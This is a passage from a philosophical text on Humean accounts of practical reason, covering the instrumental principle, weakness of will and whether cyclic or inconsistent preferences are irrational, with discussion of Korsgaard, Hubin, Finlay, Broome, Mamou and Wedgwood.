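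Williams adds several kinds of deliberation that are not about causes. One is working out how to combine ends, for instance by ordering them in time. A man who wants both to raise children and to sail round the world may think he must choose, until he realises that he could sail after the children have left home. Another is finding what would constitute an end. If a couple want an entertaining evening and settle on a dinner or a film, that will be the entertaining evening rather than a cause of it. When two ends conflict and cannot both be satisfied, a person can also consider which matters more to her. Williams insists that this does not require a single commodity of which each end supplies some amount. The figures of 10 and 3 assumed such a commodity, but a woman torn between a job abroad and her elderly mother may have no common scale for them.

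Mistakes in the first two kinds of deliberation are usually factual errors. The sailor falsely believed that his ends were incompatible, and a couple who are bored by their film were wrong about what they would enjoy. Mistakes in weighing are harder to identify. If the woman takes the job and then realises that her mother had mattered more to her all along, she misjudged her own desires. But she may have had no settled view until she made up her mind. In that case there was no fact about her desires that she could get wrong, and later regret wouldn't show that her decision was mistaken when she made it. So a Humean has to accept that in some of the hardest choices people face, no option is a mistake as long as they get the facts right.

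### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper that first appeared in 1997, argues that Humeans cannot explain what is wrong with someone who fails to take the means to her ends. Christine Korsgaard is an American philosopher who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. She observes that most philosophers accept the instrumental principle, which is that one ought to take the means to one's ends, but that few have asked what gives it authority. Her argument against the Humean runs roughly as follows:

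1. A principle is a norm for a person only if she could violate it.
2. On the Humean view, a person's end is whatever she wants most.
3. What she wants most is whatever she in fact pursues.
4. So if she does not take the means to something, it was not her end.
5. So she cannot violate the instrumental principle.
6. So the instrumental principle is not a norm for her.

The first premise comes from Kant, who thought that "ought" applies only to beings who can fail to do what they ought to do. The argument depends mainly on the third premise. If it is true, the woman who boards the bus knowing the odds shows that she wanted to avoid the train more than she wanted to arrive on time, and the woman at the bus stop shows that she didn't want to go to the interview. Whatever either of them did, we could describe it as the pursuit of her strongest desire.

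Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that Humeans cannot explain practical irrationality by pointing out that people often take the wrong means by mistake. A person who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a false judgment, but there is nothing wrong with her will. To be practically irrational, she would have to violate a principle of reason by her own lights. If people always take what they believe to be the means to their ends, the instrumental principle only describes how beliefs about means affect them. "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would mean that you would be motivated to go if you understood what the visit would do for you. Korsgaard compares this with saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. Even if we could predict just as reliably that people would cry and stamp their feet when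 criticised, we would not conclude that reason requires them to.

Korsgaard thinks the Humean cannot escape this problem by distinguishing a person's ends from what she actually pursues. If a person's ends are what she has reason to want, then reason assesses ends, which Humeans deny. If they are what she "really" wants, as opposed to what tempts her at the moment, then the Humean has to claim that she ought to pursue what she really wants. That claim goes beyond the instrumental principle, because it does not tell her to take a means to anything. Korsgaard concludes that reason can require us to take means only if it also requires us to adopt certain ends.

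### The king who is never disobeyed

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, defends the Humean against this argument. He begins with a king from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* who wants above all to be obeyed. The king forbids the prince to yawn, but when the prince cannot help it, the king orders him to yawn. When the prince is then too frightened to yawn, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. Asked to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody disobeys him, but he has no authority over anything. Korsgaard charges that the norms of the Humean theory are empty in the same way.

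Some economists and philosophers have held the doctrine of revealed preference, which says that preferring one thing to another is just choosing it or being disposed to choose it. Hubin agrees that, on this doctrine, people cannot go against the advice to do what they prefer. But he thinks the fault lies in the doctrine, not in the Humean theory, which does not need it. People's choices can be good evidence of what they want without being the same thing as wanting it. This amounts to rejecting Korsgaard's third premise.

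He also doubts the first premise as it stands. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the experimenter told volunteers to give electric shocks to another person, who actually received none. A volunteer who refused because one should not harm the innocent was following a norm he could not have broken, since pressing the button would have hurt nobody. According to Hubin, the king's commands are flawed because he fits them to what his subjects will do anyway. A norm that people never break can still guide them, provided nobody arrived at it by predicting their behaviour.

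To show that the Humean theory can criticise people, Hubin describes a woman, Amelia, who keeps provoking quarrels with her overbearing mother. She makes the provoking remarks intentionally, but she neither wants nor pursues the quarrels, so the Humean can say she has a reason not to make the remarks. In a second version, Amelia pursues harmony because she thinks it will eventually lead to the healthy relationship she most wants, when in fact only standing up to her mother will achieve that. The Humean can therefore criticise what she pursues as well as what she does.

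This second Amelia has misjudged her means, and Korsgaard would class her with the vinegar drinker. Hubin himself says in a note that she is not irrational if she doesn't know that standing up for herself would work better. Another version of the case is more useful against Korsgaard. In it, Amelia knows that her efforts to repair the relationship are hopeless, but she keeps making them at the expense of everything else she cares about. Hubin applies Hume's phrase about choosing insufficient means to her. But Hume was describing people who deceive themselves about causes, and Amelia is not deceived. She fails by her own judgment, as the woman at the bus stop does. Elsewhere in the paper, Hubin says more generally that someone makes "a special kind of practical error" if what she does would not achieve her ends even in the world as she believes it to be.

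Hubin replies to Korsgaard's second dilemma that "a person ought to pursue what she really wants" is the Humean thesis itself, so accepting it adds nothing to the Humean's view. He thinks the real worry behind the dilemma is about where reasons come from. A person's reason to take the train comes from her aim of arriving on time, but if she has no reason for that aim, it seems unable to give her a reason to take the train.

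Hubin answers with an analogy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is legally valid if it passes the tests set by the legal system's most basic rule, but that rule is neither valid nor invalid. People simply accept it. Asking whether the rule is valid would be confused, like asking whether the metre bar in Paris, once the standard for the metre, was really a metre long. Likewise, an act is advisable for a person if it stands in the right relation to what she ultimately values, and there is no further question whether those values are themselves advisable.

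Hubin accepts that this answer limits what "ought" means. To say that the woman ought to take the train means only that the train best serves her ends, and nobody who rejects those ends has to endorse her taking it. He says he would urge a committed Nazi to act against the reasons the Nazi has in this sense. Humeans never claimed that "ought" expresses an unqualified recommendation, though this will disappoint anyone who expects one.

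### Taking the means or giving up the end

The instrumental principle can also be read in two ways, which imply different accounts of what has gone wrong. On the narrow-scope reading, if you have an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, you ought to take that means. On the wide-scope reading, you ought to avoid having the end and believing the means necessary while not taking it. You can comply with this version by giving up the end as well as by taking the means.

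Finlay gives an example against the narrow reading. A man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, then realises that he could get one only by stealing it. On the narrow reading, reason now requires him to steal. The sensible thing is to drop the plan, but that would free him from the requirement without satisfying it. On the wide reading, dropping the plan is one way to satisfy the requirement.

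On the wide-scope reading, neither the man's intention to give the ring nor his unwillingness to steal is mistaken on its own, but he cannot reasonably keep both. Means-end failure differs in this respect from a factual error such as taking petrol for gin, where we know which attitude should be given up because one of the person's beliefs is false. The wide-scope principle does not determine which attitude to give up, so the woman at the bus stop would satisfy it equally well by walking to the station or by deciding to skip the interview.

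A Humean can say more about her by considering her desires instead of the requirement. Arriving on time is worth 10 to her and the train costs 3, so she has much more reason to walk to the station than to give up. If the husband wants not to be a thief far more than he wants to give the ring, he has most reason to drop the plan. These claims about reasons have the narrow form, but they avoid Finlay's objection because Williams and most other Humeans hold only that a desire gives someone a reason, which other reasons may outweigh. The husband can have some reason to steal the ring without it being true that he ought to.

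The option of giving up the end also makes more sense for intentions than for desires. Finlay imagines someone who values world peace and believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. He should not do it, but it would be absurd to demand that he stop valuing peace, which he might be unable to do. People can want things they have rightly decided not to pursue. A wide-scope principle therefore has to concern what people intend or have otherwise committed themselves to bringing about.

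### Finlay's two tests

Finlay argues that even the wide-scope principle is not a norm of reason. He is a Humean who agrees with Korsgaard that no desire-based theory can account for an instrumental command of reason, but he concludes that there is no such command. He sets two tests that any such command must pass. The possible violation test requires that a person be able to act otherwise than the norm directs. The reasonable expectation test requires that anyone who reflects be able to see that the demand is legitimate, since it is supposed to come from reason alone.

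He then revises the principle step by step so that it passes the second test. It cannot require people to perform superhuman feats, to take means they have never heard of, or to take every available means to the same end, so it has to concern means that they believe necessary. (If there are three ways of doing something, the necessary means is to take one of the three.) A man who sets out to take the means but trips over his shoelaces is not thereby irrational, so the principle has to concern what he intends and not whether he succeeds. With the option of giving up the end added, the principle becomes that if you intend an end and believe some means necessary to it, you ought either to intend the means or to stop intending the end.

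Finlay thinks people have this in mind when they find the instrumental principle obvious, but that it fails the first test because nobody can violate it. To intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, which is the same as intending to take the necessary means. This alone doesn't show that someone who intends an end also intends the particular act she believes to be the means, because we don't intend everything we know we are doing. If you turn on the light to avoid stepping on a kitten, knowing that this will startle the fish, you intend to turn on the light but not to startle the fish. Finlay argues that means differ from side effects in this way. As long as you believe that you can find the kitten only by turning on the light, your efforts to find it will be directed at the switch, and he thinks that is what intending to turn on the light consists in.

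Other versions of the principle are easy to violate, but Finlay thinks they are unreasonable. On one such version, we are bound by our past resolutions until we consciously cancel them. Finlay replies that if he resolved as a child never to make his own children eat vegetables, and then forgot about it, he is not irrational when he makes his daughter eat hers. He concludes that no reading of the principle is both possible to violate and reasonable, and that it seems compelling only because people shift between readings.

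The weakest point in this argument is the claim that an intention always directs a person's efforts while it lasts. If an intention is a disposition, it might exist without showing itself on some occasion, just as a fragile glass may survive a fall. The woman at the bus stop has ironed her shirt and arranged for a neighbour to collect her son, and she will be distraught at ten o'clock. It seems arbitrary to insist, just because she isn't walking to the station, that she no longer intends to go to the interview. Finlay would say that she still wishes she were going but no longer intends to. Both descriptions fit what she does, so his case depends on a theory of what intentions are.

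Finlay thinks "ought" is still useful if he is right. He holds that speakers who use it always presuppose some end and recommend what would serve it. A viewer of a crime documentary can say that the murderer should have used a gun without endorsing the murder or citing a command of reason. In this sense, the woman who is wrong about the roadworks ought to take the train, whatever she believes about the bus.

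### Taking the means as part of having an end

Sharon Street, an American philosopher who defends Humean constructivism, tries to keep the instrumental principle without making it a command from outside. On her view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values, given the facts, and some of the standards for what follows are part of what it is to value anything. Suppose a woman claims that she has conclusive reason to be at an interview and is fully aware that the train is the only way to get there, but sees no reason whatever to take it. On Street's view, she doesn't really think she has conclusive reason to be there, just as a man who calls himself a bachelor and mentions his wife doesn't really think he is a bachelor.

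The condition about full awareness allows for error. People seldom have all their values and all the relevant facts in mind at once, so they overlook reasons that follow from what they value. Street's claim also concerns what a person judges she has reason to do, not whether she does it. The woman at the bus stop may correctly judge that she has reason to take the train, and so meet the condition for valuing the interview, but still fail to go.

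Critics argue that Street faces a dilemma. If Street denies that the instrumental principle has any authority, then nothing follows from a person's values about what that person has reason to do, since the step from valuing the interview to having a reason to take the train relied on this principle. If Street accepts its authority, she accepts a requirement that applies to everyone with values, whatever those values are, and she no longer has grounds for rejecting a Kantian view, on which morality applies to everyone in the same way. Either way, the critics say, Humean constructivism is unstable, and its supporters should become Kantians or sceptics about reasons.

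The second alternative looks less threatening than the critics suggest. A requirement that is part of valuing anything does not give anybody an end. It only tells people to take the means to ends they already have, whether those are onion rings or revenge. To show that morality has the same status, a Kantian has to show that nobody can value anything without valuing other people's interests or humanity in general, which Street denies. She must admit that one standard applies to people regardless of their particular desires. A Humean who holds that reasons depend only on desire may find that awkward, but can answer that the standard is part of what it is to have a desire.

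### Weakness of will

All these views have to deal with weakness of will, or akrasia, in which people act against their own judgment about what it would be best to do. Finlay's example is a smoker who has resolved to quit but lights another cigarette. In the usual case, Finlay points out, the smoker has not given up a necessary means, because he could smoke this one and still quit tomorrow. Finlay thinks this is part of what makes the habit so hard to break. But suppose the smoker has resolved never to smoke again, starting now. Finlay finds it impossible to imagine him lighting up while he still intends this. He must have abandoned the resolution or altered it, perhaps by telling himself that the deadline has not yet passed in the Pacific time zone.

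Korsgaard describes a similar case, in which a woman is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. Finlay again says that she is no longer resolved to ride. The philosopher Joseph Raz has suggested that guilt and inner conflict can show that a person has kept an end she isn't pursuing. Finlay replies that we feel guilt and conflict just as much over things we only wanted to do, or thought we should have resolved to do.

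People who give in to temptation often tell themselves something false, for instance that just this once will do no harm. One might therefore treat weakness of will as factual error caused by the craving, but Korsgaard thinks the addict's will fails first and he then invents the belief to hide the failure from himself, much as people who have acted oddly under post-hypnotic suggestion make up a plausible reason. In principle, a Humean can test this by finding out whether the belief affects the choice. If the smoker would put the cigarette out once convinced that it would do harm, his choice depended on a false belief. If he would find another excuse instead, it did not, and correcting his beliefs will not help him.

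Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, notes that people can skilfully pursue ends they don't endorse. Procrastinators, for example, show extraordinary talent in avoiding work they regard as worthwhile. A lecturer who skips her class to go to the beach may plan the trip perfectly, and so take the means to her end, but she chose that end against her own view of what she had most reason to do. Wallace argues against Korsgaard that choosing something therefore cannot consist in accepting a principle that recommends it. He also thinks that explaining such cases requires a capacity to choose in addition to beliefs and desires.

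Humeans try to account for irrationality using only desires, by distinguishing among them. Finlay suggests that when we ordinarily call someone irrational, we judge her by her calmer or more stable desires. A footballer who commits a foul in a rage and loses his team the match has acted irrationally because he acted on a few seconds' desire to hurt his opponent, against a desire to win that he had held all season. Similarly, the smoker acts on a passing urge against a lasting wish to quit. On this account, we can criticise both of them without showing that they held a false belief or violated a command of reason.

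A change to the interview example helps explain why lasting desires should count for more than passing ones. Suppose that the woman reaches the station and feels such horror at the crowd that her aversion to taking the train rises from 3 to 7 for a minute. The train is now worth 9.5 − 7 = 2.5 to her and the bus 3, so she goes back to the bus. She has chosen correctly by her desires at that moment. Ten minutes later the horror has gone, her aversion is back to 3, and she is sitting in traffic wishing she had taken the train. A subjectivist who bases a person's reasons only on what she wants at the moment of choice has to say she made no mistake, but one who bases them on what she wants over a longer period can say she did, even though she was right about the roadworks, the odds and the crowd.

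## Inconsistent preferences

The woman who fled the crowded station preferred the train when she set out, the bus a minute later, and the train again once she was sitting in traffic. She changed her mind twice, but she had a clear preference at each moment. Preferences are inconsistent only if a person holds them at the same time and they cannot all fit into a single ranking. Several more ordinary conditions look much like inconsistency to an observer, and a Humean has to set them aside before asking whether inconsistency is a kind of error.

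### Conflicts, gaps and cycles

People often have desires that they cannot satisfy together. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, imagines someone who wants to read John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover because it would be illuminating, but who also wants to avoid hundreds of pages of earnest argument. Neither desire is a mistake. Decision theorists use "preference" to mean a ranking of one whole option above another that takes into account everything the person cares about. If she would on balance rather read the book, she has two conflicting desires but only one preference, and she may still feel reluctant while reading it.

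A person's preferences are incomplete when they don't rank two options, even as equal. Wedgwood takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which someone has to choose between a career in the army and a career in the church. He prefers neither, but he isn't indifferent between them. If he were, adding $500 to the army salary would make him prefer the army. He still prefers neither career, although he prefers the army with the $500 to the army without it. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness* (2021), Broome argues that in such cases it is vague which option is better, as it can be vague which of two colours is redder. A Humean has no reason to call this incompleteness an error, because the man's desires may not settle the matter. Wedgwood also doubts that rationality could require complete preferences, since the standard theorems need a ranking of infinitely many prospects and human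 minds are finite.

Suppose a diner prefers tiramisu to panna cotta, panna cotta to cannoli, and cannoli to tiramisu, all at the same time. Her preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A second diner has the first two preferences but has never compared tiramisu with cannoli. She also violates transitivity, but she can comply by adding a preference, whereas the first diner has to give one up. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2018) marks such differences by distinguishing requirements of consistency from those of completeness and closedness (having the attitudes that follow from those one already has).

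The wording of a question can also reverse which option most people prefer. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. In another version, 400 people will die under programme C, while under D there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most people choose D, even though C has the same results as A, and D the same as B. Because Tversky and Kahneman put the two versions to different groups, they did not show that any one person held both preferences.

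If one person did choose both A and D, she may not have noticed that the two pairs of programmes were the same. That would be a factual error, which a little arithmetic could correct. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, raises the possibility that she cares about more than how many people live or die, or that "being saved" and "not dying" mean different things to her. In either case, choosing both need not be inconsistent. If neither is true, and she still wants both A and D after seeing that the programmes match, her preferences are inconsistent.

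Change over time is the easiest condition to confuse with a cycle. If the diner makes her three choices on three different evenings, they may reflect a cycle or a change of taste, and we cannot tell which from a list of her orders. Wedgwood makes the related point that someone may be disposed to like wine more than beer in one mood, and beer more than wine in another. This is not clearly irrational as long as the two dispositions never manifest at the same time.

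### The money pump

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they can cost a person money for nothing. Suppose the diner has a plate of tiramisu and £10, and each of her preferences is worth more than £1 to her. She prefers cannoli to tiramisu, so she pays the waiter £1 to swap them. She then pays £1 to swap the cannoli for panna cotta, which she prefers, and another £1 to swap the panna cotta for tiramisu, which she prefers to panna cotta. She now has the tiramisu she started with and only £7. The waiter can repeat these trades, which philosophers call a money pump, until she has no money left.

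It works only if she takes the offers one at a time without looking ahead. Suppose she knows that the waiter will make exactly these three offers. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with tiramisu and £7. She would rather keep the cannoli and £9, so she refuses the second offer. She has then paid £1 for a dessert she prefers to the one she had, and her preferences still form a cycle.

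People whose preferences contain no cycle can lose money in much the same way. Someone who changes his mind may pay £1 to swap desserts and another £1 to swap back. The man with the two careers can lose more. Suppose he has the army post with the extra $500. He has no preference between this and the church, so he might agree to switch. He also has no preference between the church and the army post without the $500, so he might switch again. He would then have something he definitely likes less than what he started with.

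A person with cyclic preferences need not lose anything either. She may never meet a waiter who wants to exploit her, or she may meet an eccentric who gives £1,000 to everyone with such preferences. In the second case her cycle would make her richer, but if it was irrational before, it still is. So losing money can't be what makes cyclic preferences irrational, though it may be a symptom of their irrationality.

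The problem is clearer if she can take one dessert from a tray holding all three. Whichever she takes, she would rather have one of the others, so her preferences cannot guide her choice, even though she hasn't lost any money.

Whether a Humean can call cyclic preferences irrational depends on what preferences are. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, identifies two thoughts that make a cycle look like a contradiction: that preferring F to G and G to H implies preferring F to H, and that preferring F to H contradicts preferring H to F. Both thoughts would be natural if preferences were judgments that one thing is better than another, since "better than" seems to work like "taller than". But for Hume a passion represents nothing, so passions cannot contradict each other as statements can. They can only motivate conflicting actions, which is no more an error than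 both wanting and not wanting to read Rawls.

The cautious Humean will therefore say only that the diner's preferences serve her badly, since they may cost her money and leave her dissatisfied with any dessert on the tray. A bolder Humean can add that a preference, unlike a mere pull towards a thing, is supposed to settle what a person would take after considering everything, and cyclic preferences cannot do this. On this view, the cycle is a defect in her preferences even if she never meets the waiter. Street similarly treated taking the means as part of valuing an end.

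Calling the defect irrational still doesn't show that the diner has a reason to remove it. Broome (2007) asks whether the fact that rationality requires something of you gives you any reason to do it, and finds no satisfactory argument that it does. He also rejects the suggestion that requirements of rationality get their authority from helping us achieve other things we ought to achieve. A Humean can accept this scepticism. If the diner wants to keep her money, or to enjoy her dessert without wishing she had another, she has a reason to sort out her preferences. If the cycle never frustrates any of her desires, then on the Humean view calling it irrational describes her state of mind but gives her no reason to change it.

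### Extreme and moderate Humeans

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that Humeans cannot even count cyclical preferences as a defect. He starts from the Humean belief that no single preference is irrational, not even a preference for what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good. An extreme Humean holds that no combination of preferences is irrational either, while a moderate Humean holds that some combinations are.

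Moderates recognise two kinds of irrational combination. The first involves means and ends. If you prefer one act's result to another's, and don't care about the acts themselves, it is irrational to prefer the act whose result you like less. The second is inconsistency, which includes preference cycles and violations of other axioms of decision theory. Most people who call themselves Humeans are moderates, since few want to say that nothing is wrong with the diner.

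Some cyclic preferences look sensible. Amartya Sen described a guest whose host offers her a choice of two pieces of fruit and will eat the other one. Offered a big apple or an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Offered an orange or a small apple, she takes the orange. But when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. She seems to prefer the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big one. Nobody would call her irrational, because taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one. If we include the rudeness in the description of the options, the cycle disappears.

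Broome's own example, which Mamou reconstructs from the 1993 paper and from Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991), concerns a man called Maurice. Given the choice, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. Like Sen's guest, he can say that he has four options and not three, since staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is different from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He can then rank them consistently:

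1. staying at home when the alternative is Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering.

The same method can remove any cycle of preferences, which is why Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" Three options make three possible pairs. If we describe each option separately for each alternative it might face, we get six options, each of which appears in exactly one pair. Transitivity constrains a person's choices only when two of them share an option, as the diner's first two preferences share the panna cotta. Since no two choices now share an option, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. The diner can say that cannoli chosen over tiramisu is a different option from cannoli turned down for panna cotta, which makes her as consistent as Maurice.

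Transitivity still requires something of Maurice. He ranks home above Rome in the first case, and Rome above mountaineering, so he must also prefer staying at home when the alternative is Rome to going mountaineering. But he can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home becomes the fourth option on his list. Broome calls preferences practical if they are between options that a person could actually choose between. He concludes that transitivity doesn't constrain practical preferences unless something limits how finely we may describe the options.

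He considers two possible limits. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If the fear of looking like a coward doesn't make that rational, staying at home is a single option and Maurice's preferences form a cycle. The second is to let any two descriptions count as different options, but require a person to be indifferent between them when the difference gives no rational ground for a preference. If looking like a coward is no such ground, Maurice is required to be indifferent between the first and last items on his list, but he isn't.

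Both limits rely on a judgment about which differences may rationally matter to someone. A moderate Humean cannot make that judgment, because that would mean condemning a preference for its content. If Maurice prefers one way of staying at home to another, the Humean has no grounds for calling it irrational to care about the difference. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either accept such a limit, and so stop being a Humean, or join the extreme Humeans and condemn nothing that people actually choose.

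### Which differences the person cares about

James Dreier proposed in 1996 that a Humean can try to limit the descriptions by asking which differences matter to a person, without saying which ones should. We ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turns down when he goes mountaineering. His preferences are irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, but not if he does care. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rank staying at home when the alternative is Rome above going mountaineering. The finer description requires this preference, although he can never act on it.

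Mamou objects that the test gives wrong answers, and he offers two invented cases. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for a different reason. She prefers the mountains to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Her preferences make sense, although nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test, because the option that changes for her is Rome. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she also happens to pass the test, which has nothing to do with why her cycle makes sense. The test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient.

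Dreier could extend the test to every option that might change depending on its alternative. Mamou thinks this would demand too much, since people would have to work through many imaginary choices before they could count as rational. This objection is fair if people must carry out the test themselves, but the Humean needs the test only as evidence of what they care about, and other evidence is usually easier to get.

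Maurice's case shows what such evidence might be. Suppose staying at home is worth 10 to him if nobody thinks him a coward and 2 if people do, while Rome is worth 8 and mountaineering 5. Nobody will think him a coward for turning down Rome, so he prefers home to Rome by 10 to 8. People will think him a coward for turning down mountaineering, so he prefers mountaineering to home by 5 to 2. He also prefers Rome to mountaineering by 8 to 5. One fixed set of values therefore explains all three choices. It also predicts that he will stay at home if his friends will never hear that he had the chance to go mountaineering. If he would go even then, the fear of looking like a coward doesn't explain his choice, and either something else explains the apparent cycle or his preferences really are cyclic.

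Mamou considers the objection that if we ask Maurice simply about staying at home, he should give it a single place in his ranking and so have no cycle. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, staying at home has one value, which is the average of its values in the two cases weighted by their probabilities. With the same numbers and an even chance of looking like a coward, it is worth 6 to Maurice, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. Mamou replies that a person who insists on knowing exactly what an offer includes might be odd but would not be irrational. This seems right, because when Maurice chooses, he knows which alternative he is turning down, so staying at home is worth 10 or 2 to him, not 6.

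Mamou's main reply to Broome is that decision theory assumes a description of the outcomes that includes everything the person cares about, and covers only how to be consistent given that description. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, for example, assumes that you care about the money and not the colour. If you did care about the colour, the description of the outcomes would have to include it. Maurice can offer the description with three options or the one with four, but he cannot claim that both are complete. His preferences are irrational if the three-option description is complete, but not if the four-option one is. Decision theory does not determine which is complete, and Mamou thinks the moderate Humean does not need a view on this. He denies that moderate Humeans must reject Broome's two limits, because their view neither allows nor forbids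 limits on description.

This shows that transitivity isn't empty once we have a description, but it doesn't fully answer Broome. Moderate Humeanism is a view about what people may rationally prefer, so the Humean must still answer questions that a formal theory doesn't address. If Maurice may choose his description after the event, he can still escape every charge of inconsistency. Mamou acknowledges that someone could argue against Humeanism before anyone has described the options. He leaves that question open and calls for a separate theory of how to represent decisions.

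The Humean can answer this by making the right description depend on the person's desires. Philip Pettit had already suggested in 1991 that people are moved by the properties of options, such as letting John see the film he wants to see tonight and disappointing his mother. Two options differ for a person if they differ in some property that she cares about. Which properties she cares about is a fact about her that she can be wrong or lie about, so she can't avoid a charge of inconsistency just by inventing a finer description. This answer doesn't require anyone to decide which properties it is rational to care about.

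The answer limits what the Humean can criticise, because a diner might care, for no further reason, which dessert she turns down. If she does, the Humean must accept that her preferences are consistent. The money pump doesn't show otherwise, because after her three trades she has tiramisu that she chose over panna cotta, which to her is different from what she started with, and she has paid £3 for the difference. The moderate Humean therefore can't condemn a cycle from a person's choices alone, and must first find out what she cares about. Broome is right that this is less than moderates usually claim, but they can still condemn the cycle of an ordinary diner, who would say that it doesn't matter to her which dessert she turned down.

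### Wedgwood's objection

Wedgwood attacks a more ambitious view, which he calls neo-Humean. It defines a rational choice as one that maximises expected utility, where utility measures how strongly the person prefers things. The definition works only if a rational person's preferences are transitive and meet several other conditions. Wedgwood argues that these conditions do not have to hold for any state of mind that a Humean could call a preference. He considers three candidates: likings, choices and judgments of value.

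Likings can't be the preferences that rationality requires to be consistent, because they are partial. The reader of Rawls likes one thing about the book and dislikes another, so her likings give no single ranking, yet she isn't irrational. A Humean may say that only what she wants all things considered counts. Wedgwood replies that such a desire would have to result from reasoning, so it would really be a choice or a judgment.

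If preferences are choices, the example of the two careers creates a problem. When only the army and the church are on offer, the man regards both as eligible. When the army with an extra $500 is added, the ordinary army post is no longer eligible, but the church still is. On Wedgwood's account of preferences as choices, the man now prefers the church to the ordinary army post, though he didn't before. No fixed set of utilities can represent both facts. The Humean might describe the army post differently according to what else is on offer, as Maurice did with staying at home. But the theorems that derive utilities from preferences need the same outcome to appear in many different gambles, and an outcome that exists only in one situation cannot. Describing outcomes this finely may therefore make a person's preferences consistent but impossible to measure.

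A Humean can answer more simply that the man rejects the ordinary army post because he prefers the better-paid one, regardless of the church. If we define his preference between two options by what he would choose when offered only those two, he has no preference between the church and the ordinary army post in either situation. Wedgwood's puzzle comes from inferring a preference between two options from a choice among more than two.

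That leaves judgments of value. Wedgwood shows that preferring one thing to another can't just be believing that it is better. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident that A is better than B, but only by 1, and 40 per cent confident that B is better than A by 20. You believe that A is probably better, yet you should choose B, since on average A is worse by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 1 = 7.4. You should choose according to how good you expect each option to be. These expectations are transitive for the same reason that numbers are. But then, Wedgwood says, goodness explains everything that preference and utility were meant to explain, so they are redundant. He concludes that rational choice aims at an objective kind of goodness, a view he calls neo-Aristotelian.

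According to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez thinks that a theory based on which outcomes are really better could not guide action, because we cannot use that relation itself when we deliberate. Wedgwood largely avoids this problem by letting a person's degrees of belief about goodness guide her. But his argument doesn't show that the goodness has to be objective. A subjectivist can say that an option is good for a person to the extent that it serves her desires, and that she should choose what she expects to serve them best, since her expectations will be just as transitive.

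This reply assumes that her desires have strengths that one can compare and add up. Where they don't, as with the two careers, there is no best option, but a subjectivist already has to accept that some hard choices are like this. Wedgwood's argument is a bigger problem for those who hope to build a complete theory of rational choice from consistency alone.

### Which preference should give way

Even when a person's preferences are clearly inconsistent, the inconsistency doesn't show which one is mistaken. The diner can remove her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences. If she reverses her preference for cannoli over tiramisu, her ranking becomes tiramisu, panna cotta, cannoli. If she reverses her preference for panna cotta over cannoli, it becomes cannoli, tiramisu, panna cotta. If she reverses her preference for tiramisu over panna cotta, it becomes panna cotta, cannoli, tiramisu.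 Each reversal puts a different dessert first, so consistency alone doesn't determine even which dessert she should order.

Contradictory beliefs have the same structure, and Broome's *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) puts avoiding them first among the requirements of rationality. If someone believes that the restaurant closes at ten and also that it is open until midnight, logic doesn't determine which belief she should give up, but she can call the restaurant to check. An objectivist about value thinks the diner could in principle do something similar by finding out which dessert is really better. A Humean thinks there is no such fact, only further facts about the diner and the desserts.

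Those facts are sometimes enough. She may prefer cannoli to tiramisu only because she thinks the kitchen fills them to order, when they come from a packet. That preference rests on a factual error, so it is the one to give up, and the Humean can say so without appealing to consistency. If none of her preferences rests on a false belief, but one is a passing whim and the other two have lasted for years, she has some reason to keep the two. If all three are equally settled and well informed, nothing in her desires favours one correction over another. A friend could then truthfully tell her that her preferences are inconsistent, but not that ordering the cannoli would be a mistake.

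## How far correction may go, and the ends it leaves untouched

Humeans say that the diner should give up her preference for cannoli if she has it only because she wrongly thinks the kitchen fills them to order. But a preference that rests on a false belief is still a preference. If only desire makes things valuable, it isn't clear why this one should count for less than her other preferences.

### What entitles a subjectivist to correct desires

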